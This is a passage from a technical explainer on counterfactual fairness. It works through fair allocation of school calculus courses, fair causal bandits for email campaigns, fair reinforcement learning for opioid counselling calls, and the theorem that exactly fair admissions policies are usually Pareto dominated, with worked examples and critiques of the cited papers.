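Cᵢ measures how close the nearest funded calculus course is, Pᵢ does the same for other advanced classes, and Fᵢ is the number of full-time counsellors. Each Greek letter is an average of three coefficients, one for each racial group, weighted by that group's share of the school's pupils. A calculus course can therefore have a larger effect on exam-taking at a school with more white pupils. Kusner and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the schools' records. They started the allocation from an imaginary city where no school offered calculus.

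To measure privilege, they compared each school with three versions of itself: one with only Black pupils, one with only Hispanic pupils and one with only white pupils. Some invented figures show what the cap then does. Suppose the model predicts these rates of exam-taking:

| | All Black | All Hispanic | All white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a course | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| With a course | 30% | 31% | 36% |

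A school that is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 60% white has a predicted rate of 28.6% without a course and 33.8% with one. A school that is 80% Black, 10% Hispanic and 10% white goes from 28.1% to 30.7%. The first school gains twice as much, so a department trying to maximise the total gain would fund it first. But with a course, the first school's predicted rate is 3.8 percentage points higher than it would be if all its students were Black, while the second school's is only 0.7 points higher. A tolerance of 0.034, or 3.4 points, therefore allows the course only at the second school.

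Without a cap, 23 of the 25 courses went to majority-white schools, mostly in lower Manhattan and Brooklyn. At τ = 0.034, the method chose majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools that stood to benefit for reasons other than race. As τ increased, majority-Hispanic schools at first received more courses, then fewer as majority-white schools began to receive them. At τ = 0.097, majority-white schools had gained courses, several of them on Staten Island, majority-Hispanic schools had lost some, and majority-Black schools had about as many as at τ = 0.034.

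The 2018 paper had run nearly the same experiment. The main difference was that it gave each school a single race, that of its majority. Without a cap, all 25 courses went to majority-white schools. When Kusner and colleagues loosened the cap from 0.046 to 0.084, majority-Black schools lost all but one of their courses, while the number for majority-Hispanic schools hardly changed. Both experiments therefore support the general finding that a tight cap moves courses away from majority-white schools. The results differ on which minority group loses courses when the cap is loosened, so a department should not rely on that part of them.

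All of these figures are predictions from a fitted model. Nobody funded the courses, and the estimated effect of calculus on exam-taking comes from comparing schools that differ in many other ways.

### Schools of a single race

Kusner and colleagues chose single-race schools to measure the largest possible effect of race. But the data contain few or no schools close to this extreme, especially nearly all-white schools, because most pupils in the city are not white. The model therefore makes its predictions by extending a straight line from mixed schools. If exam-taking changes in some other way as a school approaches 100% of one group, the estimated privilege and the list of schools that pass are both wrong.

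The later paper *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) suggests that this matters in practice. It applied the method to 490 New York schools, with money for 100 courses and seven racial categories instead of three. The smallest τ for which any allocation existed was 0.567. Whichever schools got the courses, the model put at least one school almost 57 percentage points above the same school with a different racial make-up. The actual differences between groups were far smaller. About 25% of Black, Hispanic and American Indian pupils took the exams, compared with 40% of Asian pupils, the group with the highest rate. The paper does not explain the 0.567 figure. A likely reason is that some of the seven categories, such as Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, have very few pupils in New York, so the data provide little evidence about a school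 made up entirely of them.

The three-group version avoids those categories, but it also leaves out Asian pupils.

### Leaving out what race affects

If race (A) affects some of a person's features, computing their privilege requires an equation for each of those features. To avoid this, Kusner and colleagues use two models of the outcome (Y). The model for total benefit may use every feature, while the model for the cap drops all the features that A affects and predicts Y from A, the interventions and the remaining features. Any effect of A through a dropped feature then counts as part of the effect of A on Y. This approach needs an equation only for Y, which experiments could in principle estimate, provided that no hidden common cause distorts the relation between A and Y.

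The simplification makes the cap less sensitive to differences between individuals. Suppose half of a majority group have a degree that they would not have obtained as members of the minority, and the degree adds 100 to their income. The other half have no degree and would not have had one as members of the minority either. The true privilege is 100 for the first half and 0 for the second. Because race affects who has a degree, the model for the cap leaves degrees out and assigns everyone the average privilege of 50. If the cap τ is 60, everyone passes, even though half of the group have a true privilege of 100.

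The New York model assumes that race has no effect on a school's counsellors or advanced classes, because it holds both fixed when the school's racial make-up changes. If schools with mostly Black pupils have fewer counsellors because of past discrimination in funding, the measured privilege of majority-white schools leaves out this disadvantage, and the cap would be too lenient towards them. Dropping counsellors and advanced classes from the model used for the cap would solve this problem, but it would give the less individual measure just described.

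### Choosing the tolerance

The method requires a value of τ but includes no rule for choosing one. The 2018 paper advises decision-makers to solve the problem for a range of values and report the trade-off between total benefit and privilege. This is a sensible way to find where the decision changes, which in the housing example is only at a threshold of 50. A housing department would still have to judge whether a privilege of 50 is acceptable, or whether avoiding it is worth 50 in lost income.

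Sometimes the range of usable values is itself discouraging. Kusner and colleagues give the example

Yᵢ = [1 if i belongs to the majority] + Zᵢ + Uᵢ,

in which the intervention helps everybody equally. Every majority member has a privilege of 1 whatever the decision-maker does, so no allocation satisfies a τ below 1. The 2018 paper says that the remedy in this case is to design a better intervention, since no algorithm can make this one reduce the gap.

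The example also shows that the cap counts advantages that existed before the decision. If every school has the same τ and one school is far ahead under every allocation, τ has to be large enough for that school and may then be too large to restrict any of the others. Something like this seems to have happened when Bynum and colleagues reran the experiment, because the cap changed almost nothing even at the smallest possible τ. The table gives the predicted percentage change in exam-taking for three of the seven groups and for all pupils. Disparity is the sum of the differences in exam-taking between every pair of groups.

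| How the 100 schools were chosen | Black | Hispanic | White | All pupils | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new courses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.429 |
| Highest total, no cap | +1.21 | +0.72 | +1.48 | +0.97 | 1.435 |
| Highest total, τ = 0.567 | +1.20 | +0.69 | +1.46 | +0.95 | 1.435 |
| Lowest disparity | +1.76 | +0.24 | +0.42 | +0.66 | 1.386 |
| Lowest disparity, no group worse off | +1.78 | +0.54 | +0.74 | +0.85 | 1.394 |

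With or without the cap, maximising the total left the groups slightly further apart than funding no courses. The last two rows show the alternative that Bynum and colleagues propose, minimising the disparity directly. It needs no τ and no counterfactual about race. Their model predicts how a course would change exam-taking within each group, and uses race only to sort pupils into groups. People who object to treating race as a cause can therefore still use the method.

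Minimising disparity also has drawbacks. Without the extra condition in the last row, it reduced exam-taking among pupils of two or more races by 1.35%. Hispanic pupils, who had one of the lowest rates, gained less than they did under the cap. Even the best allocation reduced the disparity by only 3%, so calculus courses may be a weak way to close this gap. The method also selected a considerably different set of schools when Bynum and colleagues divided pupils by gender as well as race.

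## Keeping a learning system within the fair subset

Kusner and colleagues estimated the effect of a calculus course at each school before choosing any schools. A retailer that emails its customers may start with no such estimates. It learns how well an email works by sending it, so it has to discover which actions belong to the fair subset while taking them.

### Learning by acting

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. For the retailer, each round brings a new customer with features x. The system sends one email, z, and observes an outcome Y, called the reward, such as whether the customer clicks. It doesn't observe the rewards the other emails would have produced.

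*Regret* measures how much reward the system loses while learning. It is the expected reward of the best action minus that of the chosen action, added up over all rounds. If the best email gets 0.30 clicks per customer and the system sends one that gets 0.25, regret rises by 0.05. A good method makes regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per customer shrinks towards zero.

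A standard method is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose one email has an estimate of 0.30 and a margin of 0.02, while a less familiar one has an estimate of 0.25 and a margin of 0.10. UCB sends the second, because its total is 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the first. If that email turns out to be poor, its margin shrinks and UCB stops sending it.

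### The fair causal bandit

Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, add a fairness test to this method and call the result F-UCB. For a customer with features x and protected attribute a, the counterfactual difference of action z is

Δ(z) = E[Y(a, z) | x] − E[Y(a′, z) | x],

and the action is fair if |Δ(z)| ≤ τ. (The paper itself writes S for the protected attribute, A for the action and R for the reward.) This is counterfactual privilege with a limit in both directions, so a customer may not lose more than τ from their protected attribute either. Because it is a form of outcome fairness, the system may send men and women different emails.

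In each round F-UCB goes through five steps:

1. **Sort the experience into cases.** The causal graph shows which few variables carry all the influence of customer and email on the reward. Each combination of their values is a case, w. The system keeps the average reward of each case and the number of times it has occurred, N_w.
2. **Estimate the reward under both values of A.** For each action, average the rewards of the cases, weighted by how likely each case is for this customer. Then do the same with the other value of A.
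3. **Add a margin.** Take the absolute difference between the two estimates and add Σ P(w) √(8 ln(1/δ) / N_w), where P(w) is the probability of case w and N_w counts as 1 if the case has never occurred. A smaller δ makes the system more cautious.
4. **Drop doubtful actions.** Remove every action for which the difference plus the margin is more than τ.
5. **Choose the best of the rest.** Pick the remaining action with the highest upper bound on its reward, observe the result and update the case it fell into.

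The retailer might reach the following point with τ = 0.1 (the numbers are invented):

| Email | Click rate, actual A | Click rate, other A | Difference | Margin | Difference plus margin | F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | Drops it |
| New product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Drops it |
| Newsletter | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Keeps it |
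| Survey | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

F-UCB sends the newsletter unless the survey's reward is much more uncertain than the newsletter's. The new-product email is probably fair, but the system does not yet have enough evidence to send it. It can gather that evidence by sending other emails, because different emails lead to some of the same cases. But if only the new-product email leads to a particular case, the system may never get the evidence it needs.

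The method requires the designer to know the causal graph and the probability of each case. The two estimates in step 2 are exact only if A affects none of the customer's other features. Otherwise F-UCB has to use upper and lower bounds.

### Two simulations

Huang and colleagues tested F-UCB in a simulated email campaign with gender as the protected attribute. A company chooses each email's product, purpose and sending time, which gives 36 possible emails for eight types of customer. The causal graph reduces these 288 combinations to 12 cases, defined by the sending time, the template and how well the email fits the customer.

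In a second simulation, the system recommended one of 16 types of YouTube video to each of 5,000 people from a dataset of adults, with sex as the protected attribute. The comparison here was Fair-LinUCB, an earlier method by Huang and others that aims for fairness between groups rather than for each individual. Both simulations ran for 5,000 rounds, and the figures are averages over five trials. F-UCB made no unfair decisions in either simulation.

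| τ | Email: unfair decisions by UCB | Email: regret of F-UCB | Video: unfair decisions by Fair-LinUCB | Video: regret of F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,030 | 392 | 2,053 | 361 |
| 0.2 | 1,383 | 364 | 1,221 | 332 |
| 0.3 | 482 | 355 | 602 | 323 |
| 0.4 | 141 | 318 | 82 | 303 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 314 | 6 | 296 |

Fair-LinUCB had lower regret, about 250. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated reward being a weighted sum of features, as Fair-LinUCB assumes. In the email campaign, two bandit methods that use the causal graph without a fairness test made slightly more unfair decisions than UCB, up to 3,473 at τ = 0.1, so using the graph did not by itself make the decisions fairer.

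These results look like a clear success, but they do not fit the formulas in the paper.

### Checking the margin

At τ = 0.1, an action can pass the test only if its margin is 0.1 or less. Huang and colleagues set δ to 1/t² in round t, so in the last round ln(1/δ) is 2 × ln 5,000, or about 17. If every relevant case has occurred N times, the condition becomes

√(8 × 17 / N) ≤ 0.1,

which requires N to be about 13,600. The whole simulation had only 5,000 rounds to divide among 12 cases. Even if every earlier round had fallen into a single case, the margin would have been 0.165 in the last round and wider in all the others except the first, where the formula gives zero. From the second round on, F-UCB should therefore have had no action left to choose. At τ = 0.5, it should have had none for at least the first 380 rounds or so.

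The appendix does not explain how the fair subset could have contained anything. Its proof uses a margin half as wide, which still requires about 3,400 observations per case. The conference version (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2022) has the same margin and results.

One possible explanation is that the program used a narrower margin than the paper. The formula allows for random reward noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, but the simulation used 0.1. A margin scaled to that noise would be a tenth as wide and need about 136 observations per case. Most of the run would then be feasible, though the first rounds still would not be.

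A separate problem is that UCB's count of 3,030 unfair decisions conflicts with the equations that generate the email data. In those equations, gender affects the reward only through the customer's search query, which affects how well an email fits. Switching gender changes the average query value by at most 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 4. This changes the probability of a given level of fit by at most 0.125, and the expected reward by less than 0.02, whichever email the company sends. Every email is therefore fair at τ = 0.1, so UCB could not have made any unfair decisions.

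Huang and colleagues may have counted decisions whose estimated difference exceeded τ, or let the choice of email change along with gender, but they do not say. Until somebody reruns the experiment, the table is weak evidence that F-UCB prevents real unfairness, although the method's logic does not depend on the table.

### Starting from a safe policy

F-UCB needs at least one action to pass the test in the first rounds, when the system has learned almost nothing. Huang and colleagues assume that every round has a safe policy, meaning one whose counterfactual difference is no more than τ. But the system may not be able to identify that policy, in which case the margin rules it out along with all the others.

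Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025) raise this objection in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*. They point out that the proof for F-UCB builds on work on constrained bandits by Pacchiano and colleagues, who require the designer to know a safe policy in advance and describe this knowledge as absolutely necessary.

The safe policy also appears in the guarantee for F-UCB, which limits regret to roughly

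√(number of cases × number of rounds) / (τ − Δ₀),

where Δ₀ is the largest counterfactual difference of the safe policy. If the safe policy only just meets the tolerance, the denominator is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless.

The proof also works only if the best policy is itself fair, because Huang and colleagues define regret by comparison with the best policy overall, whether or not it is fair. In the retailer's example, the discount email earns 0.40 and the newsletter 0.22. If the discount is unfair and the newsletter is the best fair option, a fair system earns 0.18 less than the best policy in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret should instead be measured against the best fair policy, as later papers do.

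A lottery with equal odds would be safe from the first round if the designer wanted only action fairness, but under outcome fairness even doing nothing may be unsafe. A retailer can often avoid this problem by running a trial before launch to certify one email as safe. A hospital that runs such a trial has to accept that it may treat some of the patients in it unfairly.

### Allowing some unfair decisions at first

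Chen and colleagues accept this cost openly. Their system may violate the tolerance while it learns, and they limit the total violation instead. In each round it picks the action with the highest value of

estimated reward − φ × (estimated |Δ| − τ).

The penalty φ starts at zero. It rises after the system takes an action whose estimated difference exceeds τ and falls after one whose estimated difference is below τ. Chen and colleagues prove limits on regret and total violation that grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. They do not need a known safe action, but they assume that some lottery over the actions would keep the average difference below τ by a margin.

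*Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) shows that this is not enough, because a learning system observes rewards only under each customer's actual value of A. If a service's customers all belong to one group, its records would be the same whether or not what it offers works equally well for the other group. Huh and colleagues construct a pair of worlds like this and prove that, for every method, expected regret and violations in at least one of them add up to at least one-eighth of the number of rounds, however long the system runs.

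Learning what is fair therefore requires *coverage*, which means that when the system tries actions at random, the rewards it observes must carry information about everything the counterfactual rewards depend on. *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2026) adds a strong version of this condition, which each action must satisfy separately. Huh and colleagues require only that all the actions together satisfy it.

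Their own method explores at random for a fixed number of rounds, m, and then uses what it has learned. It keeps every action that the data have not yet shown to be unfair, whereas F-UCB keeps only those shown to be fair. In the retailer's example, the difference for the new-product email lies between −0.03 and 0.13. Part of that range is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the method keeps the email and probably sends it. The discount's difference lies between 0.12 and 0.18, so both methods drop it.

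Exploring for longer increases the loss at first but improves later choices. If the system runs for T rounds and explores for m of them, exploration adds a loss of up to m. Later errors add about T/√m, because estimates improve with the square root of the number of observations. The two losses are similar when m is about T^(2/3), which for a million rounds means exploring for roughly 10,000 (ignoring constants). Huh and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases no method can make the combined loss grow more slowly than T^(2/3), even with coverage. The square-root limits in the earlier papers therefore need further assumptions.

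In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the new method had fewer violations than Chen and colleagues' two methods. But Huh and colleagues multiplied their uncertainty ranges by 0.01, while the theory requires a factor of more than 11. The margins the proofs require seem far too wide for practical use, both here and in F-UCB, and a designer who narrows them loses the guarantee.

### When today's action changes tomorrow's features

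In a bandit problem, the email sent to one customer has no effect on the next customer. But many institutions deal with the same person repeatedly. A clinic that calls a patient this week changes how much pain the patient reports next week, and next week's decision depends on that report. Unfairness can build up because race or sex affects the first report, the first report affects the first decision, and both affect all later reports and decisions.

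*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) presents an early approach. The designer first specifies the causal paths by which A may not influence decisions and outcomes, as in path-specific fairness. The method then looks for a fair world as close as possible to the one that produced the records. In this fair world, the average effect of A along the forbidden paths is zero or very small. Finally, it finds the sequence of decisions that works best there. Nabi and colleagues prove that the resulting policy also meets the fairness limits for new people. Because the limits apply to averages, they do not guarantee fairness to each individual.

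*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) extends the individual standard defined in 2017 to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy for a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The test applies at every step and compares the person with a counterfactual version who has the same background factors and received the same past actions. If an earlier, biased system denied somebody help, the counterfactual version of that person was denied help too. The definition therefore tests the policy's next decision and does not compensate for earlier ones.

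### Giving the policy both histories

The method works by reconstructing how each person's history would have looked under every value of A. Suppose a patient's pain, X, follows these invented equations:

X₀ = 5 + A + U₀ and X₁ = 0.5X₀ + A − Z₀ + U₁.

A is 1 or 0, and Z₀ is 1 if the patient gets a call from a counsellor in the first week. A patient with A = 1 reports 6.5, gets the call and then reports 3. The background factors must be U₀ = 0.5 and U₁ = −0.25. With A = 0, the first report would have been 5.5 and the second would have been 0.5 × 5.5 − 1 − 0.25 = 1.5.

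The second calculation has to start from the counterfactual 5.5. Starting from the actual 6.5 would give 2 and leave out A's influence through the first week's pain.

The policy then receives both numbers, 1.5 and 3, in place of the report. It would have received the same pair if the patient had belonged to the other group, so it cannot treat the patient differently because of A. The method also replaces each reward with the average of what it would be under each value of A, weighted by group size. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then learn a policy from these inputs and rewards. As with the insurer's formula 3X − 3A, the clinic must know each patient's protected attribute to compute the inputs, which some laws forbid.

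Wang and colleagues assume that background factors simply add to the features, as they do in these equations. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace this with a weaker assumption and use percentiles:

1. In the first week, find the patient's percentile among people with the same value of A, and look up the value at that percentile in the other group.
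2. In each later week, find the percentile among people who also had the same features and action the week before. Then look up that percentile among people in the other group who had the patient's *counterfactual* features and the same action.
3. Do the same for the rewards.
4. Train the policy on the reconstructed histories.

The two methods give different answers when one group varies more than the other. Suppose pain among comparable patients is normally distributed, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for A = 1, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for A = 0. A patient with A = 1 reports 6, which is 1 above that group's average and at its 84th percentile. The 2025 method adds 1 to the other group's average and gets 5. The 2026 method takes the other group's 84th percentile, which is 6.

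Percentiles give the right counterfactual only if a single number summarises the background factors behind each feature and a higher number always means a higher value of that feature in every group. A person would then keep the same rank whichever group they belonged to. This is a strong claim about individuals, and Silva's counterexample with two background factors shows that data cannot confirm it.

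Zhang and colleagues think the assumption is plausible when the hidden factor is something like the severity of a patient's pain, and less plausible when the factor helps one group and harms another. They also assume that nothing else in the model affects A and that the same equations apply every week. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that the policy becomes fairer and closer to the best possible one as the counterfactual estimates improve.

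In their simulations, with up to 2,000 people followed for 20 steps, the new method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. Methods that reconstructed each step separately did worse because they did not account for how earlier steps affect later ones. The simulations favoured the new method because the data met its assumptions and violated those of the 2025 method. Zhang and colleagues report that the two methods perform comparably when background factors are additive.

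### Counselling calls for opioid patients

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to records of 207 patients from PowerED, a study that used reinforcement learning to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Every week for 12 weeks, the program chose a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a live counsellor for each patient. The features are each patient's pain and how much it interferes with daily life, and the reward is 7 minus a self-reported score for risky use of medication.

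Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs may not make such a system fair. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A program that relies on reported pain could underestimate their need and give them fewer live calls.

In the table, unfairness is the share of decisions that would have been different if the protected attribute had a different value. The last column gives the estimated total reward when that attribute is ethnicity. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

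| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age | Total reward (ethnicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the protected attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 57.26 |
| Leaves it out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 57.36 |
| Percentiles, each week separately | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 57.27 |
| Additive method (2025) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 57.19 |
| Percentile method (2026) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 57.26 |
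| Random choice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 56.92 |

Leaving out the protected attribute removes most of the unfairness without visibly reducing reward. The percentile method reduces unfairness further for education, ethnicity and age, but roughly one decision in ten still depends on the attribute. For sex, it does slightly worse than leaving the attribute out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with reported pain, in which case the correction mostly adds estimation errors.

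The comparison also favours the new method in one respect. Nobody knows the patients' true counterfactual histories, so Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness with histories that the percentile method itself had estimated. The scores in the table will therefore be wrong if that method's assumptions are wrong.

The total rewards hardly differ. Random choice gets 56.92 and the best policy 57.36, while each policy's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With so few patients, the records do not show that choosing calls by reported pain helps, let alone how much fairness reduces the reward.

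The reward also leaves out counsellors' time, which the original study was designed to save. A policy that gave every patient a live call each week would be fair in its actions and would lose nothing in this calculation, but few clinics could staff it. Zhang and colleagues leave resource limits to future research, so their method does not yet restrict its choices to actions that a clinic has the resources to provide.

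## What the requirement costs, and who bears the cost

In the opioid patients' records, fair and unfair policies earned about the same reward. But *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) argues that fairness usually leads to worse results on other goals, often needlessly. It proves that a decision-maker with two goals who insists on exact fairness could almost always have done better on both.

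### A college with two goals

A college sees each applicant's race and test score, together written x, and chooses a probability of admission, d(x). It can admit at most a share b of its applicants. It wants its students to graduate, and it also wants to admit more people from a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities. The value of admitting somebody is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if in the target group],

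where λ is zero or more. If λ is 1/4, the college would accept one graduate fewer in exchange for four more admissions from the target group.

Suppose 1,000 people, half of them from the target group, apply for 500 places. The target group has 200 high scorers and the other group has 300. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%, whatever their race. The "mixed" policy in the table admits all 200 high scorers and 60 low scorers from the target group, plus 240 high scorers from the other group.

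| Policy | Target group admitted | Target group graduates | Other graduates | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 200 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Mixed | 260 | 184 | 192 | 376 |
| Lottery for everyone | 250 | 140 | 160 | 300 |

The mixed policy beats the lottery on both goals, so the college should prefer it for any value of λ. The lottery is therefore *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning every decision-maker in a given class would prefer some other policy within the budget. The mixed policy does not dominate "high scorers only", because the latter produces more graduates.

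### Computing the best fair policy

Sort applicants into types by race and score. Let pᵢ be the share of applicants who are of type i, uᵢ the value of admitting one, and dᵢ their probability of admission. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability that a person of type i would have been of type j if they had belonged to the other group. The college maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ dᵢ

subject to these limits:

- Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ ≤ b, with every dᵢ between 0 and 1.
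- dᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ dⱼ for every i.

The last line, counterfactual fairness, requires a person's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group.

This is a linear program, like the one for funding calculus courses, but easier to solve. The college may use lotteries, so the variables don't have to be whole numbers, and admitting one applicant does not affect whether another graduates. The difficult part is finding the values of q, which have to come from a causal model.

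### Why fair policies are usually dominated

A policy that isn't dominated must admit applicants in each group who score above a cutoff and reject the rest. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one of the same race, which would add graduates and leave diversity unchanged. With two groups, the college can choose only one cutoff freely, because the number of places then determines the other. Fairness has to hold among both low scorers and high scorers, and a single free cutoff can achieve that only by a coincidence that a small change in the mix of applicants would undo.

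Nilforoshan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" leaves room for exceptions, but they are as rare as a dart landing on the exact centre of a board. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The decision-makers agree on who is worth admitting at all, and rank applicants of the same race in the same order. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
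- Every group includes some applicants worth admitting.
- The values u(x) are spread smoothly, with no large block of applicants tied. The same must hold jointly for each person's actual and counterfactual values.
- Fairness has to hold separately within at least two classes of applicants, such as low and high scorers. Counterfactual fairness has to hold for every type, so it meets this condition.

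The theorem also covers principal fairness (the standard that the surgical team could not verify) and a causal version of equalized odds. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) restate the finding more cautiously, writing that such definitions "typically" lead to dominated policies.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. A third are in the target group, and there are places for half of all applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The equations imply an average score of 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. With λ set to 1/4, the best policy under each fairness definition they tried was strongly dominated, and the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone a 50% chance of a place.

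The size of the loss follows from their equations. The lottery admits about 16,700 people from the target group, and about 30,800 of all admitted students graduate. Admitting the top half of each group by test score would admit just as many people from the target group, and by a rough calculation about 38,000 students would graduate. Slightly lowering the target group's cutoff from there would produce both more admissions from that group and more graduates than the lottery does.

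### When only a lottery is fair

The small example shows why fairness can rule out everything except a lottery. Suppose a high scorer from the target group would have had a 90% chance of a high score in the other group, and a low scorer a 40% chance. To match the number of high scorers in each group, the chances in the opposite direction must be 60% and 10%. The fairness conditions are then

d(target, high) = 0.9 d(other, high) + 0.1 d(other, low)

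d(target, low) = 0.4 d(other, high) + 0.6 d(other, low)

d(other, high) = 0.6 d(target, high) + 0.4 d(target, low)

d(other, low) = 0.1 d(target, high) + 0.9 d(target, low).

Some type has the highest chance of admission, say the other group's high scorers. Their chance is an average of the target group's two chances. Neither of those is higher, so both must equal it. The other group's low scorers then have the same chance too, because theirs is an average of the same two numbers.

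The general theorem uses a variable W that the college can compute from x and that race does not affect. If anyone could, with some probability, have had any of the feature values found among people in the other group with the same W, then every counterfactually fair policy depends only on W. If the college sees only race and test score, there is no useful W, and everybody must have the same chance of admission. If it also records age, which race does not affect, a fair policy may depend only on age.

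An appendix shows that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose all high scorers in the target group and a third of its low scorers would have scored high in the other group. Some of the q's are zero, but chains of possible counterfactuals still connect all four types. A fair policy has to treat everyone in a chain alike, so a lottery is again the only option.

### Why error-term predictors escape

Predictors built from error terms satisfy counterfactual fairness and still give different people different scores. This is consistent with the previous result because these predictors rely on the assumption that each person's counterfactual features are known exactly.

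Suppose race lowers the score of everyone in the target group by exactly 10 points and has no other effect. Half of each group is strong and half is weak. Strong applicants score 60 in the target group and 70 in the other group, and weak applicants score 50 and 60. A target applicant who scored 60 would certainly have scored 70 in the other group, so the chains now connect strong applicants only with strong ones and weak only with weak. The college can admit exactly the strong applicants by setting cutoffs of 55 for the target group and 65 for the other. If 80% of them graduate, this gives 400 graduates and 250 admissions from the target group. No policy produces more graduates, so the fairness requirement does not reduce the number of graduates in this case.

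The same happens whenever A and X determine U. The counterfactual features then have only one possible value, which violates the equal-probability theorem's condition if W is empty. The domination theorem doesn't apply either, because the counterfactual value is a function of the actual one, so the two cannot be jointly spread out. But if W is set equal to U, the equal-probability theorem applies and implies that every fair policy is a function of U. FairLearning produces this kind of rule from error terms.

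Strictly speaking, the college needs to know the counterfactual features, not each background factor. For example, if a score is the sum of knowledge, luck and a fixed racial effect, the college can remove the racial effect even though it cannot separate knowledge from luck.

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such exact counterfactuals unrealistic, because race probably affects test scores differently for different people. Their own lottery result depends on this assumption. Their equation for the test score includes a term that multiplies opportunities by preparation, so moving an applicant out of the target group raises the score by an amount that varies from person to person and averages 9 points. Without that term, the gain would be exactly 8 points for everyone, and cutoffs 8 points apart would be counterfactually fair.

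An effect that varies between people is more plausible than a fixed one, but it makes exact equality a very severe requirement. Silva's counterexample gave each person two background factors, one for each value of A, with correlation ρ. If ρ is 1, the college can admit everyone whose score X − A is above zero. For any lower ρ, only a lottery is exactly fair. Yet at ρ = 0.999, only about 1.4% of applicants would get a different decision under this cutoff if they were in the other group, and at ρ = 0.9 about 14% would. A decision-maker who accepts a small average difference could therefore keep the cutoff at ρ = 0.999. The theorem is a good reason to allow some tolerance, but a weaker reason to abandon the requirement.

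### Who loses, and which policies are allowed

The theorem compares policies from the point of view of people who run or judge admissions. Applicants may see things differently. These are their chances in the small example:

| Applicants | Mixed policy | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, high score | 100% | 50% |
| Target group, low score | 20% | 50% |
| Other group, high score | 80% | 50% |
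| Other group, low score | 0% | 50% |

High scorers of both races lose under the lottery, and those in the target group lose the most. The target group as a whole gets 10 fewer places and 44 fewer graduates, which supports Nilforoshan and colleagues' warning that a fairness constraint may harm the people it is meant to protect. But low scorers gain from the lottery, so switching to the mixed policy would not benefit everyone.

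The mixed policy also treats applicants with the same score differently by race. If the law forbids this, the college can choose only one chance of admission for high scorers, h, and one for low scorers, which must be 1 − h to fill the places. It then admits 300 − 100h people from the target group and produces 200 + 200h graduates. Raising h produces more graduates but admits fewer people from the target group, and lowering it does the reverse, so no race-blind policy dominates the lottery. Whether a fair policy is dominated therefore depends on which actions are allowed, and the policies that dominate it may be illegal.

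### A right, or a route to better outcomes

A defender of counterfactual fairness can reply that it was never meant to maximise anything. Nilforoshan and colleagues themselves describe it as a formal version of the legal idea of disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. If people have a right against such treatment, someone rejected because of their race still has a complaint even if the admissions policy produces more graduates. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* likewise connects fairness measures to the egalitarian standards that justify using them in different contexts.

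This reply shows that a dominated policy is not automatically wrong, but it is less convincing as a defence of the lottery. The lottery halves a strong target-group applicant's chance of a place, and in return guarantees only that they would have had the same poor odds in the other group. If the only fair policy ignores qualifications, the college should first look for better evidence about its applicants.

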